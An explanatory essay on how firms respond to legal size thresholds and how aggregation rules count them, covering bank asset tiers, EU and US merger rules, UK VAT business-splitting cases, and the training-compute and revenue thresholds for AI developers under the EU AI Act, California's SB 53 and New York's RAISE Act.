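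The method can also underestimate the cost of crossing a threshold if many banks cross anyway, as many Pakistani taxpayers did at the jumps in their income tax. A bank may cross because it has already hired the compliance staff it would need, or because its customers keep depositing money.

The estimate also depends on how much profit a bank gives up by staying below the threshold. Suppose a bank would be most profitable at $51 billion. Its last billion dollars of lending probably goes to its least promising borrowers and may add only $1 million a year to its profit. If so, the bank would stop at $50 billion to avoid a duty costing slightly more than $1 million. An analyst who assumed that the last billion earned 1%, like the rest, would infer from the same decision a cost of at least $10 million. Nobody can observe what the unmade loans would have earned, so the $1 million estimate is probably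 only a rough order of magnitude. It is also an average, and the bank in the earlier illustration would lose $7 million from the debit-fee cap alone.

### When Congress moved the line

In 2018 Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which loosened the rules for all but the largest banks. It kept the $10 billion threshold for consumer supervision and debit fees but ended the stress tests that began at that size. To carry out the law, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold in 2019 with a series of tiers, which took effect in 2020. Siedlarek and Wang list the main differences between the tiers.

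| Total assets | Main duties added at this step |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | A stress test by the Fed every two years; liquidity requirements |
| $250 billion | A stress test by the Fed every year and one by the bank every two years; a further limit on borrowing; tighter liquidity rules |
| $700 billion | A stress test by the bank every year; stricter liquidity rules; market losses on certain securities must count against capital |

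Total assets determine the category for most banks, but heavy foreign business or reliance on short-term borrowing in financial markets can move a bank into a stricter one. The few US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system have their own category and face a capital surcharge.

Siedlarek and Wang could compare banks' behavior before and after the change, as researchers had done with Pakistan's turnover tax. They used quarterly data on banks from 2016 to 2023. While the $50 billion line was in force, about three-quarters of the quarterly observations with assets between $40 billion and $60 billion were below it. After regulators removed the line, that share fell, and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often as before.

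Banks clustered below the new thresholds. Those with between $80 billion and $120 billion in assets had been spread fairly evenly before the change, but afterwards the number at around $90 billion rose sharply. Clustering increased less at $250 billion. Siedlarek and Wang suggest that this is because a bank crossing $100 billion faces entirely new requirements, while one crossing $250 billion mostly faces stricter versions of requirements it already has.

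The evidence for the new clusters is limited because there are so few banks of this size. Five banks grew past $100 billion in assets after the change, compared with four before it, and four grew past $250 billion, compared with two. Only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion at any time from 2020 to 2023, too few to study the $700 billion threshold. The increase below $100 billion is also rather far from that threshold for banks trying to stay just under it, though some may have wanted a safety margin.

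The pandemic makes the data harder to interpret. Government payments to households swelled bank deposits from 2020, and inflation then raised the dollar value of assets, so more banks would have crossed the thresholds anyway. This could account for part of the doubling at $50 billion, but it can't easily explain why banks became more concentrated below $100 billion, because extra deposits should have pushed them over it. The data therefore fit banks that prefer to stay under $100 billion but cross when they have a good enough reason, as one would expect if crossing is burdensome but not ruinous.

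### Large card programmes at small banks

A company can avoid the debit-fee cap without any bank limiting its growth. Whether the cap applies depends on the combined assets of the bank that issues the card and the companies that share its owner, regardless of how many cards there are or who brought in the customers. A financial technology company that offers accounts through a phone app can therefore have a partner bank with less than $10 billion in assets issue its cards. The bank collects the uncapped fee and shares it with the technology company.

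Suppose an app has ten million customers who each spend $40 by card a hundred times a year. Fees would total $460 million at 46 cents a purchase, and half that at 23 cents. If customers keep only a few hundred dollars each in their accounts, one small bank can hold all their deposits, or the app can divide them among several banks if one isn't enough. Congress exempted small banks from the fee cap, and those banks gain from such partnerships, but so does the app company, which may serve more people than many of the banks above the asset threshold.

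Studies of bank size would largely miss this response. It might appear as a few more banks below $10 billion, because a partner bank that crossed would lose the higher fee and perhaps the app's business. But the amount of card spending exempt from the cap could grow for years without changing the distribution of bank assets.

### A harmful distortion or a useful brake?

The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, considers this behaviour harmful. Its economist Tyler Mondres argues in *End the static around bank asset thresholds* (2026) that banks manage their balance sheets to suit the thresholds instead of their communities' needs, which may limit lending. He also thinks the thresholds spread regulators' attention over too many simple banks.

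None of the studies of clustering measures how many loans were never made. If a bank with $9.9 billion in assets turns away a sound borrower, another bank with $4 billion or $40 billion may well lend to her. The loss to the economy is then much smaller than the bank's lost growth, and may be little more than the trouble of applying twice. The loss would be larger in a small town with one or two banks, or for a firm whose own bank knows it much better than a competitor could.

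Jeremy Stein argued, while he was a governor of the Fed, that the government may want banks to be smaller because the failure of a very large one can damage the whole economy and officials are likely to rescue it. The government could forbid banks to grow past a certain size, or it could make size expensive by requiring more capital from larger banks, which Stein compared to a progressive tax. Under the second approach, a bank with a very good reason to be large could still be large by holding the extra capital. Morgan and Yang extend his reasoning from capital to other duties that depend on size, so that a bank that stays small to avoid such a duty is, on this view, doing what the government wants.

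Stein's argument doesn't fit the $10 billion threshold very well, as Morgan and Yang partly concede. The failure of a bank with $10 billion wouldn't threaten the economy, and nobody designed the debit-fee cap to make banks smaller. The argument is much more plausible at $250 billion or $700 billion, but there are too few banks there to tell whether the thresholds restrain them. A threshold is also a clumsy way to tax size. It discourages a bank with $99 billion from growing but gives one with $150 billion no reason to stop until it approaches the next threshold. A bank that waits for a merger before crossing may also end up larger than it otherwise would have.

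### Raising and indexing the lines

Most of these thresholds are fixed in dollars, so inflation and economic growth bring more banks over them every year. For example, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, under which examiners assess whether banks lend in the poorer areas they serve, lets banks with assets of $250 million or less go longer between examinations. According to Congress Docket's *To index statutory thresholds, and for other purposes*, an unofficial summary of a House bill, that threshold would have to rise to $800 million to make up for past economic growth.

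US regulators and lawmakers began to act on this in late 2025. According to Mondres, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, issued a rule in November 2025 that raised several thresholds for community banks and tied them to an index. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed raising the threshold for its own living-will requirement from $50 billion to $100 billion, and the line between small and large banks in its insurance charges from $10 billion to $30 billion.

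On 21 July 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Main Street Capital Access Act by 270 votes to 155 (Ripon Advance, *House advances Barr and Hill’s Main Street Capital Access Act to Senate*, 2026). The text in the House Rules Committee's *Rules Committee Print 119–35* (2026) would have the Fed adjust Dodd-Frank's thresholds for large banks within a year and then every five years. The bill went to the Senate, where it needs 60 votes and therefore some Democratic support (Williams, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*, 2026).

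Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, suggested in January 2026 that thresholds should follow *nominal GDP*, the size of the economy in current dollars, according to Banking Dive. Citing four unnamed sources, Reuters reported on 25 September that the Fed planned to raise the $700 billion threshold to nearly $1 trillion. Some of the duties that begin at $100 billion would start at about $150 billion. U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist would have more room below the top threshold, and Western Alliance and Zions could grow past $100 billion without taking on all the current duties.

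Bowman confirmed the general plan on 6 October but gave no new figures for the large-bank categories, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). She also questioned whether $10 billion was still the right upper limit for a community bank. On 1 December she told Congress that the Fed was still developing a proposal, with adjustments every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The proposal would cover rules that belong to the Fed alone. Several agencies share responsibility for the main capital and liquidity rules, so some requirements might stay at the old thresholds until the other agencies agree to change them.

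The people who spoke to Reuters expected higher thresholds to set off a wave of mergers among medium-sized banks. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in the past decade, and James Stevens, a lawyer who advises banks, expects boards to start judging deals on their merits "rather than on the regulatory math". The figure doesn't show how many deals the thresholds prevented, because nobody knows how many there would have been without them. Critics of consolidation say mergers reduce competition and hurt consumers. If they are right, a threshold that discourages mergers does some good, even if Congress had a different purpose.

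The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gives critics a more direct argument. The bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, below the $250 billion threshold for stricter rules. The Fed's review, published that April, found that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision that followed the 2018 law had hindered effective oversight. Bowman has instead emphasised an outside review by the Starling Advisory Group, which found that committees and divided responsibility at the Fed delayed action and obscured who was accountable. Both accounts could be true. But if the lighter rules did contribute to the failure, indexing a threshold would preserve a decision that was mistaken from the start.

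The choice of index matters more over time. If prices rise by 3% a year and nominal GDP by 5%, a $100 billion threshold rises to about $134 billion after ten years if it is indexed to prices, and $163 billion if it is indexed to GDP. Mondres prefers GDP, and quotes Fed governor Christopher Waller's argument that a bank's importance to the financial system depends on its size relative to the economy. That is a good reason to use GDP for rules meant to prevent a financial crisis, but a weaker one for consumer protection rules, since economic growth doesn't make a bank treat its customers better.

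Indexing the thresholds would spare banks that merely grow with the economy, but costs would still jump at each threshold. The clusters that Siedlarek and Wang found below $100 billion suggest that some banks would gather below the new threshold instead. Adjusting the thresholds only every five years could also give banks a reason to delay growth. With nominal growth of 5% a year, a $100 billion threshold would stay fixed for five years and then jump to about $128 billion. A bank that reached $99 billion in the fifth year would have a reason to turn away deposits for a few months until the threshold rose.

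## How do aggregation rules decide what counts as one thing?

Raising a threshold does not stop a firm from splitting to stay under the new one. To prevent that, lawmakers need an aggregation rule, and the hard part of writing one is deciding which parts belong together. Existing laws mostly combine parts that occur close together in time, have the same owner, belong to the same project, or were split to avoid the threshold.

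### Deals within two years

A bank's daily total of a customer's cash is an aggregation rule with a one-day window, while EU merger law uses a two-year window. Under the merger regulation published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2004), companies must notify the European Commission of a large merger before they complete it. The main threshold is combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, with at least two of the companies each having more than €250 million in the EU. If a company sells only part of its business, only that part's turnover counts for the seller.

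The EU merger regulation counts only the turnover of the part being sold, because someone who buys a brewery from a conglomerate doesn't also get its insurance arm. But this gives companies a reason to sell in slices. Suppose a group wants to sell a division with a turnover of €400 million, all in two EU countries, to a large company that operates throughout the EU. A single sale would need a notification. If the group sold the division in two slices of €200 million each, neither would reach the €250 million threshold. The regulation's lower set of thresholds wouldn't apply either, because those require substantial sales in at least three countries.

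Article 5(2) closes this gap. If the same parties make two or more such deals within two years, the regulation treats them as a single merger that arises on the date of the last one. The parties could complete the first sale without telling the Commission, but the buyer would have to notify it of the whole €400 million before completing the second. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to avoid a review. The buyer would have to notify even if the group sold the second slice 18 months later only because it had run short of money.

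The parties can still wait until the two years are over, but waiting may cost more than it saves. Suppose the duty in the worked example were a one-off review that cost 150 and applied to anyone who bought a business larger than 100. A buyer who wanted the firm of 145 could take 72 units now and 73 after two years. He would avoid the review but lose two years' earnings on the 73 units, which come to 1,460. Few buyers would do that to save 150, though one who expected officials to block the purchase might. A window is much weaker when the person loses little by waiting, as with someone who keeps cash in a drawer.

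### Companies under one owner

A time window doesn't help much with companies that operate side by side, so lawmakers often add up everything one owner controls. In US merger law, the counting unit is a "person", which the Code of Federal Regulations (*16 C.F.R. PART 801*, 1978) defines as an ultimate parent and everything it controls, directly or indirectly. A company therefore can't reduce its counted size by splitting into subsidiaries.

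Article 5(4) of the EU regulation has a similar effect. It adds together the turnover of a company, its subsidiaries, its parents and its parents' other subsidiaries, and leaves out sales between them so that the same goods don't count twice. To count as a parent, a company must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it owns more than half of the other company's capital or business assets;
- it can exercise more than half of the votes;
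- it can appoint more than half of the board;
- it has the right to manage the other company's affairs.

If one parent company owned both halves of the firm of 145, this rule would count them as one firm. But "more than half" is also a threshold. The parent could keep exactly half the shares in the second company and give the rest to a friend who always voted as instructed. The conditions about votes and management might still apply, but officials would need evidence of who really made the decisions.

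The friend would be a *nominee*, someone who holds property in his own name but follows another person's instructions. The EU regulation counts people as acquiring control of a company if they have the power to exercise the relevant rights, even if they don't hold those rights themselves. That wording covers the person behind a nominee, although officials still have to find that person. Splitting the firm of 145 saves 90 a year, which is the duty of 150 minus the 60 that the split costs. The owner could therefore pay a nominee almost 90 a year and still save money. His main worry might be that the nominee would keep the company, which is a good reason to choose a relative.

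Lawmakers can respond by counting relatives' businesses together. HMRC's *VATVAL07400*, a page from the UK tax authority's staff manuals, reproduces such a test from company tax law. Two companies are connected if the same person controls both, or if one person controls the first and people connected with that person control the second. Connected people can include a spouse and close relatives. British VAT law uses this test to value certain sales, not to decide who must register, but a drafter could use it for a size threshold. Officials would then need to show only that the owners are related, not who gives the orders. However, the test would also combine the businesses of estranged brothers.

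### Pieces of one project

A project can be split without setting up another company. A council that needs a bridge could order the foundations under one contract and the deck under another, each below the limit for an open tender. Article 5(3) of the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement forbids authorities from subdividing a purchase if doing so keeps it outside the directive, unless they have objective reasons. Because the ban depends on the effect, nobody has to prove why the council split the work. The council can defend the split by giving an objective reason, perhaps that it ordered the second job after a flood.

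The EU's Court of Justice has taken a similar approach to projects that need an environmental assessment. In a 2008 case about Madrid's ring road, it held that authorities couldn't avoid an assessment by splitting a project. It had gone further in 1999, when it ruled against Ireland for setting size thresholds that ignored the combined effect of several small projects. Ten small peat diggings can damage a bog as much as one large one, so it makes sense for a rule meant to prevent that damage to add up everything that affects the same bog, even if the diggings have unrelated owners.

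EU merger law also has a project test. According to legalblog.ie's *Mergers & Concentrations*, several transactions count as one if they are closely connected or depend on one another. A contract may show that the second sale will go ahead only if the first does, but an unwritten understanding is much harder to find. Officials may also disagree about where a project ends. If a town builds a road to its stadium and extends it to a new hospital five years later, the town could reasonably describe the work as one project or two.

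### Arrangements made to avoid the line

Some arrangements pass all the mechanical tests. For US mergers, under 16 CFR 801.90 (Federal Trade Commission, 2010), officials disregard any transaction or "device" meant to avoid the duty to notify and apply the law to the substance of what the parties did.

The rule includes an example about a chain of twenty hardware stores, each a separate company. The owner agrees to sell all of them to one buyer under five contracts, each covering four stores for $12 million, to be completed on five successive days. The total is $60 million, which exceeds the example's threshold of $50 million before adjustments. The ordinary US rules wouldn't add up the sales, because the seller no longer owns the previous group of stores when the buyer takes over the next. The Federal Trade Commission treats the five contracts as one because their apparent purpose is to avoid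 notification.

In another example, two companies want to set up a joint venture with more than $100 million. One of them creates a shell company with $3,000 in assets and sells half of the shell's shares to the other for $1,500. Each then puts more than $50 million into the shell. Each step is exempt on its own, but the Commission treats the sequence as the creation of a joint venture, which the companies must report.

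The EU's two-year rule would treat the hardware-store contracts as one transaction regardless of their purpose. The US rule has no time limit, so it could also cover sales three years apart if officials proved that the seller had spaced them out to avoid a review. That would be hard to prove, since companies often sell things three years apart for ordinary reasons.

Officials may also be too quick to infer purpose, as IRS agents were with cash deposits. The risk to honest companies is smaller here, because officials who notice the pattern before the sale can require the parties to notify and wait. Companies that have already completed a deal without notifying can face fines.

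### How Britain moved away from purpose

The UK's power to join businesses for VAT also began with a purpose test. Since April 2024, a business has had to register under the *Value Added Tax Act 1994* once its taxable sales over a year exceed £90,000. HMRC's *VATDSAG05100* describes the usual ways of splitting a business to stay below the threshold. One person might run a pub's bar while another runs its kitchen, or each launderette in a chain might have a different owner on paper. An owner can also set up a succession of companies, each trading until its sales approach the threshold. TaxationWeb's *Separation of business activities* describes a launderette chain in which every shop was below the threshold, so none paid VAT. It suggests that competitors probably complained.

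HMRC can issue a *direction* that names the people involved and treats them as a single taxable person. The *Value Added Tax Act 1994* allowed this only if avoiding registration was a main reason for the arrangement, until Parliament removed that condition in March 1997. HMRC now has to show that the separation is artificial, taking into account the financial, economic and organisational links between the people. Under its guidance, *VATDSAG05150*, staff don't have to prove an intention to avoid VAT, only that the artificial separation resulted in avoidance. When the US Congress made cash structuring easier to prove in 1994, it still required a purpose to evade.

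The British law also addresses obvious ways to avoid a direction. A direction can cover activities that other people carried on previously, so it can treat a succession of companies as one business. HMRC can add new participants to the direction later. Everyone named in the direction is liable for the whole VAT bill.

However, a direction takes effect only from its own date or later. If officials could join the two halves of the firm of 145 only from now on, the owner would save 90 a year until they did. He could then merge the halves and pay the duty as if he had never split the firm, so he would gain from splitting even if he expected to be caught after a year.

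The owner has more to lose if officials can collect the duty for past years. Monahans' *VAT & Disaggregation* (2019), an accountants' article, explains that HMRC can backdate a registration by up to 20 years if it shows that the same person ran both trades all along. If our owner had to pay the duty for every past year, he would lose the 60 a year he had spent on the split. Ignoring fines and interest, splitting would then be worth the risk only if his chance of being caught was below 60%:

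90 × (1 − *q*) > 60 × *q*, that is, *q* < 0.6.

Showing that one person ran both trades can be difficult. HMRC says in *VATDSAG03100* that it has lost such cases because it lacked the information to answer even weak arguments. In *VATDSAG03200*, it warns staff that tribunals invariably side with traders who intended to operate separately and made a genuine attempt to do so. This helps honest traders, but it might also help an owner who pays for good advice and keeps separate bank accounts from the start.

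HMRC has a better chance of noticing a split when a registered business asks to leave the VAT register because its sales have fallen. HMRC's *VATDREG08450* tells staff who suspect avoidance not to approve the request until they are satisfied that the business has genuinely split. This check doesn't cover businesses that were separate on paper from the start.

### Couples with two businesses

Even without a family test, HMRC has sometimes joined businesses that tribunals considered separate. HMRC's *VATDSAG08100* describes Stephen and Angela Trippitt, a married couple with a pub and a bed and breakfast on the same premises. Mrs Trippitt gave her husband 35% of her takings. The tribunal accepted this as a realistic contribution to premises, telephone and utility costs, and decided that HMRC had been wrong to issue a direction joining the businesses.

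Tribunals also allowed appeals over a sandwich bar and a family catering business in BAILII's *Pemberton & Anor (t/a The Sandwich Box Plus) v Revenue and Customs* (2005), and over a family farm and its bed and breakfast in *Forster and Another v Revenue and Customs* (2011). These cases show that a shared address and surname are weak evidence of a single business, but not how often officials make mistakes, because traders who expect to lose have little reason to appeal.

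A 2019 case shows what a tribunal may consider when deciding whether two businesses are really one. Charles Caton ran a café, and his wife ran a restaurant next door. According to *Business splitting to avoid VAT*, the businesses had different leases, opening hours, tills and customers, and Mr Caton didn't know the names of the restaurant's staff. But they bought mostly from the same wholesalers, and he often described himself as the owner of the business, including on an HMRC questionnaire. The tribunal found that the businesses were separate.

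A married couple's finances are especially hard to interpret. HMRC's *Tribunal* notes on the Sea Breeze Café describe a ruling that a husband's and wife's businesses need not deal with each other entirely as strangers would. One spouse may help the other with money because they are married. That is fair to honest couples, but it also means that unpaid loans and free labour are weaker evidence of a sham than they would be between strangers.

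### The firm of 145 under each test

Suppose the firm of 145 splits into companies of 72 and 73. In one case, one man owns both, and in another, his brother owns the second company on paper. In a third case, included for comparison, a husband has a café of 72 and his wife has a restaurant of 73, which she started herself. The table applies a version of each test to all three cases. Under the time test, anything a firm has transferred to someone else in the past two years still counts as the firm's.

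| What officials look at | One owner, two companies | Brother owns the second company | Couple with separate trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers in the past two years | Joins them for two years | Joins them for two years | Doesn't join them |
| Ownership and control | Joins them | Joins them if officials can show who gives the orders | Doesn't join them |
| Ownership and control, with relatives counted together | Joins them | Joins them | Joins them by mistake |
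| Whether the parts work as one business | Joins them if officials can find the links | Joins them if officials can find the links | Shouldn't join them, but officials may misjudge |
| A purpose to avoid the duty | Joins them if officials can prove it | Joins them if officials can prove it | Shouldn't join them, but officials may misjudge |

The time test only delays the benefit of splitting. For two years the owner pays the duty and also spends 60 a year on the split, so he is 120 worse off than if he had not split the firm. He then saves 90 a year and recovers the 120 in 16 months. An owner who expects to stay in business for more than three years and four months would still split.

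A control test is much better at catching an owner who holds both companies openly, but it can also count a bakery and a garage as one business when they have nothing in common except their owner. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the duty exists. Combining them makes sense if the duty applies to large owners because they can afford an accountant, but not if it exists because large bakeries are a fire hazard.

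### What a drafter should decide first

A drafter should first decide which quantity to count, because some quantities are much harder to split or misstate than others. A payroll record, for example, is riskier to falsify than the headcount on a French tax form. The quantity should also track the harm closely enough that reducing it makes a firm less dangerous.

An aggregation rule also has to specify the unit it counts. If a reporting duty applies to a whole corporate group, an owner gains nothing by splitting a company into subsidiaries, and officials don't have to ask why he did it. But if the duty concerns damage to a bog, the best unit may be the bog rather than the corporate group.

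The window matters most when the quantity builds up over time. UK businesses check their VAT position at the end of every month by adding up the previous twelve months' sales. If the law used calendar years instead, a shop could sell £85,000 of goods in November and December and another £85,000 in January and February, and still stay below the £90,000 threshold in both years. The rolling window prevents this. Businesses that had one unusually good year don't have to register if they can satisfy HMRC that their sales in the next year won't exceed £88,000.

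The drafter needs a control test to decide which companies belong to the group. A shareholding percentage is easy to check but easy to stay below. A test of who really makes the decisions covers nominees but requires more evidence. For families, one compromise would be to count relatives together unless they show that their businesses are separate. Mr Caton could have produced his leases and till records more easily than HMRC could have found them.

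Drafters should add a purpose clause last, after their other choices have reduced the number of cases in which officials must prove motive. The clause can cover arrangements the drafter didn't foresee, such as the five hardware-store contracts, but it doesn't help with a small firm that is dangerous for reasons unrelated to avoidance. The unreported dialysis mergers, for example, harmed patients even when nobody had split a deal or changed its price.

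To deal with those cases, lawmakers can let officials designate particular firms or deals below the threshold. Companies may welcome this. Under Article 4(5) of the EU merger regulation, companies can ask the Commission to review a deal below its thresholds if at least three member states could review it under national law. Unless one of those states objects, the Commission treats the deal as if it had crossed the threshold, which spares the companies several national reviews. When officials can designate firms on their own initiative, firms below the threshold lose some of the certainty that a fixed cutoff gives them. Lawmakers can limit that loss by requiring officials to give reasons, allowing appeals and starting the duty only from the date of the decision. That start date is fair to firms that never tried to avoid the duty, but it lets firms that split on purpose keep what they saved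 before then.

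## Which thresholds apply to AI developers, and what do they count?

Most legal thresholds for AI developers count *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, or parameters, to make it better at predicting text or at some other task. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one multiplication. The European Union's stricter duties begin above 10^25 FLOP, and California's above 10^26. California and New York also use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Developers' own safety policies contain thresholds based on what a model can do.

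| Rule | Where duties begin | Counted quantity | Counting unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Above 10^25 FLOP, or when the Commission designates a model | Cumulative training compute | A model |
| California's SB 53, basic duties | Above 10^26 operations | Training compute, including later fine-tuning | A model |
| California's SB 53, heavier duties | Above $500 million, for developers that also meet the compute test | Last year's gross revenue | A developer and its affiliates |
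| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Developers' safety frameworks | A level each developer chooses | Judged ability | A model |

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Providers of models with *systemic risk* have further duties, such as testing the models for dangers, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from theft.

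Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding this threshold or of learning that it will, so notice may be due long before training ends.

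The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, so a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The provider must supply the evidence, and it can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission thinks a model with safeguards still poses risks that must be managed. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *Recital 111* mentions evidence such as the number of users, the quality or size of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Suppose a developer stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the duties, and the Commission designates the model a year later. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer, so the developer has avoided them for a year. Similarly,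 HMRC joins a British trader's businesses only from the date of its direction. But if a developer crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, its duties date back to the crossing and it can be fined.

In principle, a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk no matter how little compute was used to train it. But until the Commission adopts other tests in further legislation, only compute triggers the duty to notify under the guidelines. An unusually efficient model can therefore stay outside the system until officials notice it.

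The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's amendments of July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software (The Legal 500, 2026, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*), but didn't change the 10^25 threshold.

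### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a *frontier model*. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that a Biden-era executive order on AI, since rescinded, included the same number.

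Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If a developer and its *affiliates* together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from models it uses internally.

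An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controller. Affiliates' revenue is added to the developer's, so a developer can't get under the threshold by moving sales to a sister company. Unlike EU merger law, the rule sets no percentage for control, so officials may have to argue about what control means. Suppose a cloud company with $50 billion in revenue owns 40% of an AI laboratory with $300 million in revenue and supplies all its computers. The laboratory has the heavier duties only if the cloud company controls it.

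The revenue test is also based on the previous year, so a developer that took in $400 million last year and takes in $2 billion this year has only the basic duties until January.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as lawmakers first passed it, defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* adds that a developer counted as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that spending test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

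Unlike the new test, the old spending test added up compute costs across several models. A start-up that raised $3 billion from investors, spent $1 billion training frontier models and sold almost nothing would have been a large developer under the original text. Under the amended law, it would have only the basic duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host other developers' models, or build applications on them, have no duties as frontier developers.

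Illinois has its own measure for frontier developers, SB 315, so a company that releases a model nationwide has another set of definitions to check.

Congress could *pre-empt* these state thresholds, meaning that a federal law would override them. When New York amended its act, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described the states as leading "in the absence of federal legislation". The Trump administration has pushed for a single federal law instead of a patchwork of state ones. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and these must follow any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow.

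### Adding up the compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 11.7 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For many language models, the Commission's guidelines accept a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10^11 × 1.17 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is *pre-training*, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. The developer then uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on further training to make the model better at mathematics and programming. Each stage is below the EU line, but the total isn't:

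7 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer must notify the Commission, because the guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts, including training after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer therefore gains nothing by giving the improved version a new name. Waiting doesn't help either, because this rule has no time limit, unlike the EU merger rule, which adds up deals only within two years. Other considerations apply if a different company does the further training.

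But the Commission's position on training after release is open to challenge. Recital 111 refers to compute that improves a model "prior to deployment". A developer that had released its model after the first stage could argue that the later 4 × 10^24 shouldn't count. The Commission could reply that the developer hadn't yet deployed the improved version. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

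California's SB 53 also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model. The example model has used 11% of California's compute threshold, so its developer would have duties in Europe but not under SB 53.

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions.

| Counts towards the EU total | Need not count |
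|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other further training | Tests that don't improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data for training | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training the models whose parameters the developer merges | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| Training a model whose parameters the developer uses as a starting point | Experiments that help only by teaching researchers something |
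| | Training helper models, such as one that scores answers |

*Synthetic data is* training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it couldn't have picked the ten without the rest. Merging two separately trained models can add even more. Combining their parameters takes very little compute, but if each model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

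Some exceptions let a developer lower its total without training a weaker model. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 2 × 10^24 on generating private data and 1.5 × 10^24 on fine-tuning. Its total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. If it makes the data publicly accessible, the total falls to 8.5 × 10^24 and the model stays the same. The Commission makes this exception because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other data online. A developer might not publish the data just to avoid the duties, since competitors could then use it, but one that already planned to publish would avoid them without changing its plans. The exception for distillation could matter more, because a student model can learn a great deal from a teacher model that was expensive to train.

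The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in the reported estimate. A developer that honestly estimated 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be within the margin even if the true figure were 1.1 × 10^25. The developer must use its best judgement and document its assumptions, so it can't just pick the most convenient number in the range. But an official would struggle to tell a slightly optimistic estimate from an honest one. The developer's cloud bills and chip records might give investigators a second source, as payroll records did for French headcounts.

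Neither the EU nor the California test adds up the compute used to train separate models. A developer that trains four models from scratch with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each has used 3.2 × 10^25 in total, but none crosses the EU threshold. The developer may have good business reasons for training separate models, such as one for speech and another for programming. The separation becomes a problem if the models can be used together to do what a single larger model would do.

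SB 53 may have another gap, because its revenue test includes affiliates but its compute test doesn't mention them. If one subsidiary pre-trained a model and a sister company fine-tuned it, the group might claim that neither had used 10^26 operations. The claim looks weak for the sister company, because the definition counts the original run together with later changes, but the drafters could have ruled it out in a few words.

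### How well does compute stand in for ability?

The best argument for compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. It has to reserve the chips and plan the budget, so it can tell officials in advance. Test results arrive only after at least part of the training, when the developer may already have a dangerous model. Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of training data into one number, which the Commission considers reasonably easy to estimate. When California's Department of Technology reviews the state's law, it must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell early that they are covered and whether outsiders can check. Compute does less well on the second criterion, because the developer holds the records.

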